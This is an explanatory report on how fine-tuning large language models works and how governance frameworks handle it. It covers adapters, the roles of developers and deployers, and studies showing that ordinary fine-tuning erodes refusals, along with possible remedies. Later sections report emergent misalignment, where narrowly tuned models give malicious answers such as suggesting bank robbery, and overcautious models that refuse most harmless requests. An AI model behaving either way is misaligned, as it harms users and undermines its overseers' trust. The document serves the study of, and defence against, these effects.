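# Governing the fine-tuning of large language models, and why early frameworks leave it out

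## What fine-tuning is and who carries it out

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on new data. Organisations use it to fit a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to a narrower job, such as answering in a house style or summarising medical notes. A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights set by earlier training or adds new ones, so the fine-tuned model differs from the original even if it keeps the same name.

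Organisations that adopt AI often write a governance framework, a document that sets out risks, controls and who is responsible for what. The tests and approvals in it apply to a particular model. If a company approves a model in March and fine-tunes it in May, the March tests don't cover the fine-tuned version.

### The stages of training

Large language models are trained in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This stage uses most of the computing and gives the model most of its knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

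*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives token counts for a family of open models. The team pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens. After further stages on more carefully chosen text and a round of reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on 250 billion tokens of demonstrations, a little over 1% of the pretraining total. Customers who fine-tune a developer's model usually use far less data than this.

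A model fresh from pretraining is fluent but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Developers train it to do so afterwards. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists several methods of safety training, including training on examples of refusals and training on human judgements of which of two answers is better. All of these methods are forms of fine-tuning. The developer trains the refusals into the same network that a customer will later train again, and that later training can weaken them.

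Engineers often use "base model" to mean the product of pretraining alone, as *Controllable AI* (2026) does. For governance, it is more useful to define it as the model just before a given fine-tuning, including any safety training it has already had, because the next organisation inherits that version's test results.

### One step of supervised fine-tuning

A hypothetical bank receives thousands of complaints a year and wants a model to draft replies for its complaints staff to check, correct and send. It has 20,000 closed complaint files, each containing a customer's letter and the bank's reply, with names, account details and sums of money still in the text. At about 1,000 tokens each, the files total 20 million tokens, roughly a millionth of what the K2 Team used for pretraining.

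In supervised fine-tuning, each file becomes a pair, with the letter as the input and the reply as the target. The training software feeds the model the letter and the first few words of the reply, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software looks up the probability of the token that the bank's employee actually wrote. The lower that probability, the higher the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. For each weight it is allowed to change, the software then calculates which direction would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. It does this for every token of every reply, a batch of files at a time, and often goes through the whole set more than once.

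Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a quantity to maximise. With a minus sign in front it becomes a loss to minimise:

$$L(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\Phi$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of training pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the input (the complaint) and $y$ is the target (the reply), which is $|y|$ tokens long. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the reply. $P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to the correct next token. Training updates the weights by $\Phi \leftarrow \Phi - \eta \nabla L(\Phi)$, where $\nabla L(\Phi)$ is the list of slopes of $L$, one per weight, and $\eta$ is the step size.

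Suppose a reply opens "We are sorry" and the model, having seen "We are", gives "sorry" a probability of 0.20. That token adds $-\log 0.20 \approx 1.61$ to the loss. If a training step raises the probability to 0.25, the token adds about 1.39. Each step changes very little, and the effect comes from many thousands of them.

The formula measures only the probability of the target text. If an old reply quoted the wrong fee, the model is trained to repeat that fee. The formula also has no term for preserving what the model already did well, such as arithmetic or refusals. Engineers can add such terms or mix in other data, but they have to choose to.

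Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed target with a score. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 could check every answer in their training set automatically, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives that as the reason they did not use a separate model to predict human ratings. For less clear-cut tasks, another language model can provide the score, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using both kinds of grader on roughly 100,000 prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Our bank could write a program to check that a draft cites the right case number, but it is much harder to score whether the draft is fair to the customer.

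### Adapters

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each tuned version is as big as the original. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory and storage and has since become very common. It leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

The weights of a language model sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them $W_0$. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that an input $x$ now gives

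$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the adapter has 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many as $W_0$. These sizes are realistic. The 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* has a matrix of this shape in each of its 36 layers, as part of the mechanism that relates each word to the words before it. Rank-8 adapters on all 36 matrices would have about 2.4 million trainable numbers, compared with about 9 billion numbers in the whole model.

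At the start of training, $B$ contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before. When training ends, the engineer can either keep the adapter as a separate file or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum as an ordinary matrix. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting $BA$ removes a merged adapter. This requires a saved copy of the adapter.

For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred tuned versions then need about 354 gigabytes in all, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. On the tasks they tried, which included turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations, the adapters did as well as full fine-tuning or better. These savings make tuned models easier to store but harder to govern, because an organisation can easily own a hundred models that behave differently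 while its inventory lists only one.

The product $BA$ is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so an adapter can shift all 16.8 million entries of $W_0$ at once. The 0.4% therefore does not measure how much the model changes. The low rank restricts the pattern of the shifts. Afdideh and colleagues point out that an adapter can matter a great deal in use even though producing it takes little computing.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

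Fine-tuning is one of several ways to make a general model do a particular job, and often not the first that an organisation tries. The simplest is prompting, which means writing better instructions. Another is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank these methods by depth of customisation, from prompting at the bottom, through RAG and then fine-tuning, to distillation at the top, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

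| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that the model receives | One request, or until someone edits a standing instruction | Delete or rewrite the text |
| RAG | The documents that accompany the question | One request for each passage; the document store lasts until someone updates it | Restore the earlier documents |
| Fine-tuning, separate adapter | Added weights, next to a fixed base model | Until someone removes or replaces the adapter | Unload the adapter |
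| Fine-tuning, full | The model's own weights | For as long as that copy is in use | Go back to a saved copy of the base model |

In practice, the methods differ most in how easily they can be undone, as the last column shows. Anyone can read a prompt and see what to remove, but nobody can inspect a fully fine-tuned model and find what it learned from a particular complaint file. Training the model back towards its old behaviour produces a third set of weights, which may not resemble the first. Undoing full fine-tuning therefore requires a backup of the original weights, which somebody must have saved beforehand.

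Still, a system can change even when the model's weights do not. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish the passage that RAG supplies for one question, which is gone after the answer, from the document store behind it, which persists and has its own versions. They recommend recording updates to the store even when these don't count as changes to the model.

The bank could well use all three. It would use a standing prompt to instruct the model to write in plain English and never promise compensation. It would use RAG to supply the current fee table, which changes every few months and would become outdated if it were trained into the model's weights. It would use fine-tuning for what is hard to put into an instruction, such as how an experienced complaints handler structures a difficult letter.

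### One word for several operations

So far, "fine-tuning" has referred to at least four procedures: full supervised training, adapter training, reinforcement from a grader, and the developer's own safety training. Using one term for all of them causes trouble in records. Afdideh and colleagues classified 48 techniques for changing a trained model by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model is affected, and what type of model it is. Full fine-tuning, partial fine-tuning (which leaves some layers unchanged), and adapter training have separate rows because they affect different amounts of the model and therefore differ in what it takes to reverse them.

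Their best illustration is a made-up hospital change log entry in which staff report fine-tuning the model on recent hospital data to improve performance and bring in new clinical guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this whether the original weights changed, whether the change is permanent, or whether the guidelines are now in the weights or in a document store. In the rewritten version, staff trained an adapter while leaving the base model fixed, and separately updated the documents that a RAG system searches, which is not fine-tuning.

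The taxonomy is imprecise in places. Its table describes a "small" labelled dataset as tens to hundreds of examples, but a worked case puts 5,000 radiology reports in that class, on the grounds that the boundary depends on the model and the task. A precise entry can also be false, since the taxonomy describes what an organisation says it did. Still, the basic requirement to describe fine-tuning precisely seems right and is easy to meet. For the bank, "we fine-tuned the model" would become something like "we used supervised training on 20,000 closed complaint files to fit a rank-8 adapter for drafting replies, and left the base weights unchanged."

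### Who does the tuning

Discussions of responsibility often distinguish three roles. The upstream developer trained and released the base model, a downstream developer modifies someone else's model, and the deployer puts a model to use, modified or not. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines downstream developers broadly, including people who only build software around a model as well as those who change its weights.

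One organisation can hold several roles. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, list more parties, including the sites that host models and the firms that build applications on them, and observe that many span more than one layer. Our bank is both downstream developer and deployer. If it had bought a finished drafting tool from a software company that did the tuning, that company would be the downstream developer and the bank only a deployer. The bank might then not know that any fine-tuning had taken place.

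Nobody has a good count of downstream developers, but Williams and colleagues estimate that there are at least thousands. They cite the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which by early 2025 hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They also cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets clients modify models and grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Neither figure is a count of fine-tuners, since one developer can upload many models and a client may never tune anything. Large numbers are still plausible because fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

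The bank could tune a model by either of two routes, and its choice affects who can see, test or stop the result. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access over the internet. The bank would upload its 20,000 pairs, the provider would run the training, and the bank could then send requests to the tuned version. Changing weights requires access to them, as Afdideh and colleagues write, and on this route the provider has that access and acts on the customer's instructions. With an open-weight model, the bank would download the weights, train on machines that it owns or rents, and hold the result itself. The upstream developer might never learn of the tuning and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, cannot recall a model once it has been released.

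On either route, the drafts that reach the complaints desk depend on both the original developer and the customiser. Hacker and Holweg argue that this is true of any customised model's output, and that the deeper the changes go, the more the output depends on the customiser. They conclude that the base model should be kept. If a draft insults a customer or invents a refund, the bank can then give the same complaint to the untuned version and see whether the fault was there before.

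## How fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

Fine-tuning a model on the bank's 20,000 complaint files can make it more likely to help with a crime, even though the files contain no requests for such help and no refusals. Suppose a training step improves the way the model opens a letter and, as a side effect, cuts the probability that it declines to write a scam email from 0.99 to 0.90. The training set contains no scam emails, so the drop does not affect the loss, and later steps are not optimized to reverse it.

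This explains why damage goes uncorrected but not why it occurs, since learning to write letters could equally have left the model's refusals unchanged. Researchers have been measuring the effect since 2023, and in 2026 several groups offered explanations.

### The 2023 measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned two chat models on ordinary public data. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, and they tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat by letting every weight change. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers. A third, LLaVA-Instruct, used only for Llama, trains a model to answer questions about images.

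Before and after fine-tuning, "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" tested each model with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With the Dolly dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. LLaVA-Instruct raised Llama-2's rate from 0% to 18.8%. The Llama-2 runs followed Meta's recommended settings, so careless engineering doesn't explain the increases.

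Fine-tuning consistently weakened safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, and at least two of these would concern a bank. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not test which was responsible. People can also remove a model's safety training on purpose, but an ordinary organisation is more likely to lose it by accident.

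### Measurements on newer models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements so far in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs trained a rank-16 adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, and they repeated each run with three random seeds. Three of the five datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) were instruction-style, meaning they paired varied requests with helpful answers. The two task-style datasets were GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions.

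Two language models judged the answers to 288 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues counted a fine-tune as having weakened refusals if the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 fine-tunes met that threshold. The table gives that share for each model, with the number of fine-tunes in brackets.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tunes that kept refusals | Fine-tunes that weakened refusals |
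|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% (6) | 34.0–59.0% (9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% (6) | 23.3–33.7% (9) |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% (6) | 46.2–91.7% (9) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 1.7–15.3% (11) | 18.1–23.6% (4) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 0.3–8.3% (5) | 11.8–47.6% (10) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 0.7–11.1% (8) | 13.2–35.8% (7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% (6) | 13.2–21.9% (9) |
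| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–2.8% (6) | 11.1–21.9% (9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights tuned | 0.7% | none | 53.5–84.4% (9) |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights tuned | 3.1% | none | 40.6–70.8% (9) |

The type of data mattered most. Excluding Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a different architecture, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapter runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The task-style runs stayed within a few points of the base model, except that GSM8K raised harmful answers in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance, and runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart and 26 in the worst case. A good test result for one run is therefore weak evidence of how a rerun on the same data would perform.

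Other groups found that training on narrow tasks did reduce safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial drop in safety after adapter training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in which Cao and colleagues saw no drop. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained Llama 3 on maths problems, and its share of harmful answers on one safety test rose from 10.5% to about 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000. Cao and colleagues stopped at 200 steps, which probably explains part of the disagreement, though the groups also used different test questions.

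Organisations often tune the same model more than once. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples each of code, German news summaries and science questions, one set after another, in all six possible orders. Every order left the model less safe than it began. On average, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B, from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B, and from 2.1% to 8.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests after training on the science questions first, but an average of 47.7% when they came last. A dataset that does little harm to one version of a model may do much more to a version that has already been tuned on other data.

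Our bank's letters don't fit neatly into either style, because drafting replies is a single task but each reply is a long, helpful answer to a different request. We can't be sure from these results how fine-tuning on such data would affect a model's safety training. Cao and colleagues also left out larger models, reinforcement fine-tuning and languages other than English. The only hosted commercial model in any of these studies is GPT-3.5 Turbo.

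### What changes inside the model

If forgetting were the cause, a tuned model would no longer distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a network as it processes a request and predict whether the request is harmful. They fitted the probes on each base model and applied them unchanged to its tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that chat software adds between the request and the model's answer.

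At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. But just before the answer, fine-tunes that had weakened refusals retained a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The more refusals a model had lost, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87).

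This is good evidence against simple forgetting. The information that a request is harmful is still in the network, but it has less influence on how the answer begins. The distinction is partly lost, since on requests from sources the probes had not seen, the separation at the end of the request fell to a median of 84% in the weakened models. The probes show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

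*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training builds a route from a model's internal representation of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs the end of that route. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, in five passes, raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 6.2% to 75.4%. A version with extra training on about 10,000 refusals started at 0% and still reached 59.6% after fine-tuning. Making this fine-tuned version begin every answer with an apology reduced the share to 2.1% without changing any weights. An apology contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must still have had that knowledge.

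Their evidence for where the route breaks is weaker. They copied the internal state of the safe model's final layer into the tuned model, at the position that produces the first word, and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But that state almost completely determines the first word, so copying it would have this effect wherever the damage had occurred. They also found that refusals had become 11.2 times more sensitive to small weight changes in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for science knowledge, which points to the end of the network. Cao and colleagues, however, saw weakened and unweakened models diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Both groups agree that the distinction survives but no longer affects the answer. Where the route breaks is still unresolved.

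In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model's weights with those of an unsafe copy to find a "danger" direction, and with those of a copy given more safety training to find a "safety" direction. They then measured how far harmless fine-tuning moved the weights along each. Across three models and two datasets, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

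In Qwen3-8B, most of the movement came early in training, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Someone who checked the model partway through training could have concluded that it was still safe.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that curvature explains why fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken a model's safety training. If refusals depend on $d$ directions in a space of $n$ weights, a random step has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 8$ billion, that is one eight-millionth. But in fine-tuning, the direction that lowers the loss changes as the weights move, and this can bend a path that began at right angles to the sensitive directions towards them.

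The argument resembles the physics of a falling object. With no initial speed in the sensitive directions and a steady acceleration of strength $\gamma$, the displacement after training time $t$ grows as $\gamma t^2$. The damage grows with the square of the displacement, multiplied by $\lambda$, which measures how sharply safety worsens as the weights move:

$$\text{damage} \;\gtrsim\; \lambda(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

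Doubling the training time then multiplies this minimum damage by 16. The result applies only to early training, and only if the new task bends the path in this way. It also assumes that the base model already meets its safety objectives perfectly, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions would be enough. They call the damage inevitable when the conditions hold. But many maths and medical fine-tunes kept their refusals, which suggests that the conditions often don't hold, or that the effect is too small to matter in a short run.

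The theory is also hard to reconcile with what Wang and colleagues observed. It predicts movement that starts slowly and speeds up, but they saw movement that started fast and slowed down. This does not refute the theory, because the two groups define their directions differently. Still, the theory does not yet explain why one task bends the path and another doesn't.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

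Some training examples weaken safety much more than others, at least when training is gentle. Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly by estimated risk and trained adapters for Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000. The model answered 71.3% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest set and 2.6% after training on the least risky. Guo and colleagues found that choosing examples helped much less. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose training signals conflicted least with safety, but every model they trained on this set still answered more than half of the harmful requests. In one case, the selected examples weakened safety more than random ones did.

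The likely reason is that Guo and colleagues changed all the weights, in steps large enough to outweigh any difference between examples. In their comparison, Llama-3.1 answered 2.4% of the harmful requests after adapter training on 100 examples, against 75.4% after full tuning. Full tuning also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples the score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few organisations would use such a model. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so its owner would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

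The learning rate, which is the size of each training step, creates a trade-off between task accuracy and safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy but substantially more loss of safety, so an engineer who picks settings by task accuracy alone will tend to pick the more dangerous ones. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger steps and smaller batches did more damage to safety.

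More passes over the same data did not reliably make the model less safe in their experiments, perhaps because an overtrained model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. But when Wang and colleagues increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, the final safety score dropped from 3.8 to −0.3.

The wording around a request also affects measured harmfulness rates. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate before any tuning ranged from 1.8% to 5.5%. They attribute such differences to the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's text. An organisation that changes this instruction and tunes the model at the same time can't tell which caused a change in refusals.

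### Adding safety examples to the tuning data

Including refusals in the training set, so that the loss penalizes a failure to refuse, only partly restored safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Doubling the examples from 500 to 1,000 did not help.

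Which examples to add is a harder problem than it looks. The best candidates would be those from the developer's own safety training, and developers rarely publish them. Fang and colleagues get round this by having the model generate substitutes:

1. Prompt the base model to write requests on safety-related topics, then have the same model answer them.
2. Discard requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off the topic.
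3. Run a separate safety classifier over the answers. Where it flags an answer as unsafe, replace the answer with a safe one and label the example "difficult". The rest are "easy".
4. Mix the examples into the task data so that they make up 10% of the total, half of them difficult if there are enough.
5. Fine-tune in the usual way on the mixture.

For the bank, this would mean about 2,200 safety examples alongside its 20,000 complaint files. The loss becomes

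$$L_{\text{mix}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the share of safety examples, each $L$ is an average over its own examples, and $\lambda$ is now just a weight. With $r = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.11. A step that makes refusals less likely now costs something, although a ninth as much as the same error on the bank's letters.

Averaged over five tasks, the method cut the share of harmful answers from 6.3% to 0.6% for Llama 3, from 16.4% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5 and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The third step accounted for most of the improvement. When unsafe answers were left unchanged, 5.9% of Llama 3's answers were harmful, barely better than with no safety data. When safety examples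 made up 30% of the mixture, harmful answers rose again in most cases.

Public safety datasets don't reliably make a model safer. When Fang and colleagues mixed in BeaverTails, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose fivefold, to 31.6%, which they attribute to poor-quality examples. Zhang and colleagues drew on the same dataset but chose examples for which the reference answer was much closer to a refusal than the model's own answer. With just 1% safety data, Llama 3 answered 13.7% of harmful requests on average, compared with 59.2% when they picked examples at random. Both results suggest that a model gains most from examples it currently gets wrong.

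This remedy also causes needless refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each of their tasks, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared two ways of using these examples, training on the supplied answers and penalising the tuned model for departing from the base model's probabilities. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on 500 harmless requests that look suspicious.

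| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and matching the base model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

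Training on supplied answers almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the base model preserved its existing behavior, which is fine for Llama, whose rate of harmful answers was low, but of little use for Mistral, whose rate was high. Losing refusals can also be an improvement. Llama's base model refused 72.4% of these harmless requests, and ordinary tuning removed most of those refusals along with the ones worth keeping.

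Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so a team that checked only those scores would not have noticed the difference. At the bank, a model like this might refuse to draft a reply to a customer who describes in detail how a thief emptied her account. A more even mix of harmful and harmless examples reduced Mistral's needless refusals by 11 to 15 points in two of the task orders, but increased harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

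### Limiting the change and screening the data

Another approach is to restrict how the weights can change. Adapters already do this to some extent, and they protected refusals well in the 100-example runs but poorly in the 5,000-example runs. Other methods do it more deliberately, by penalising changes in directions that affect safety. *AsFT* (2025) tries to keep the weights within a narrow "safety basin". It reports fewer harmful answers with no loss of task accuracy, over a wider range of learning rates than methods that mix in safety data. On GSM8K, *RefusalGuard* kept more refusals than ordinary adapter training, with competitive maths scores.

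Springer and colleagues doubt that such limits can hold if they are fixed at the start, because the training path may later bend into directions that looked irrelevant. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the internal direction that most distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and found that preserving it did not predict safety, so measuring it cannot replace checking the model's answers. Matching the base model kept Mistral's direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.976, where 1 is identical), but the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on supplied refusals rotated the direction much further, to 0.718, and the model answered 1.0%.

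Screening the training data is the remedy that follows most directly from the drift account. Wang and colleagues calculate how a single training step on each example would move the weights, measure how much further that movement goes towards danger than towards safety, and add up the difference across the network to rank the examples by risk. When the ranked examples were divided into five sets, harmful answers fell steadily from the riskiest set to the safest in 10 of 12 settings, compared with 2 of 30 for competing methods.

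Scores from a model with 8 billion weights also ranked examples correctly for one with 32 billion, so a small model can screen examples for a larger one. Toxicity filters don't catch these examples, because nothing in them is toxic. The bank could score its complaint files and leave out the worst, but it would lose useful training data if those were the long, difficult letters it most wanted the model to learn from.

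Safety training can be repaired after fine-tuning with surprisingly few examples. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 safety examples after tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after tuning on 5,000. In the first case, the rate of harmful answers returned to 0%. The repaired models kept most of their general knowledge and reading ability in tests, but those tests don't measure needless refusals. A bank that repaired its model this way would still need to check whether the model refuses to answer a letter about card fraud.

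## What the tuning data can add to a model

Fine-tuning can make a model riskier even if the model still refuses everything it refused before. The training data may change the model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. The data may also pass on a trait from another model, leave a customer's details in the weights, or give the model a skill that a criminal could use.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

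In early 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Their training set paired 6,000 coding requests with code that contained a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% when they tuned the newer GPT-4.1.

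Three control experiments help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent when it gives flawed code, without warning, to someone who wanted working code. In the third control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem.

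The 20% figure probably overstates how common such answers are. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers also mixed wrong answers with correct ones, and mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were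 wrong.

### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on bad data. One of them responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the tuned models reduced them. Training may strengthen such a feature because making the model more villainous makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the training examples. The model then takes on the villain's other habits too.

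Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this account. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the untuned model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern. When they kept the content of the training data but changed its format from advice to code, or the reverse, misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also use a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards.

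These findings conflict less than they seem to. Distance predicts where the misbehaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on bad code should affect answers about marriage or politics. The steering experiments do show a cause, at least in GPT-4o. But the affected models seem unlikely to all share a single cause. When Li and colleagues took the "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

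The format of test questions can also affect how much misalignment a test finds. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small model on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. On unrelated questions, the model scored 71 out of 100 for misalignment when the question included an image and 41 when it was text alone. Both scores overstate the misalignment a typical user would see, because they scored only the worst of three answers to each question.

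### How often the effect appears

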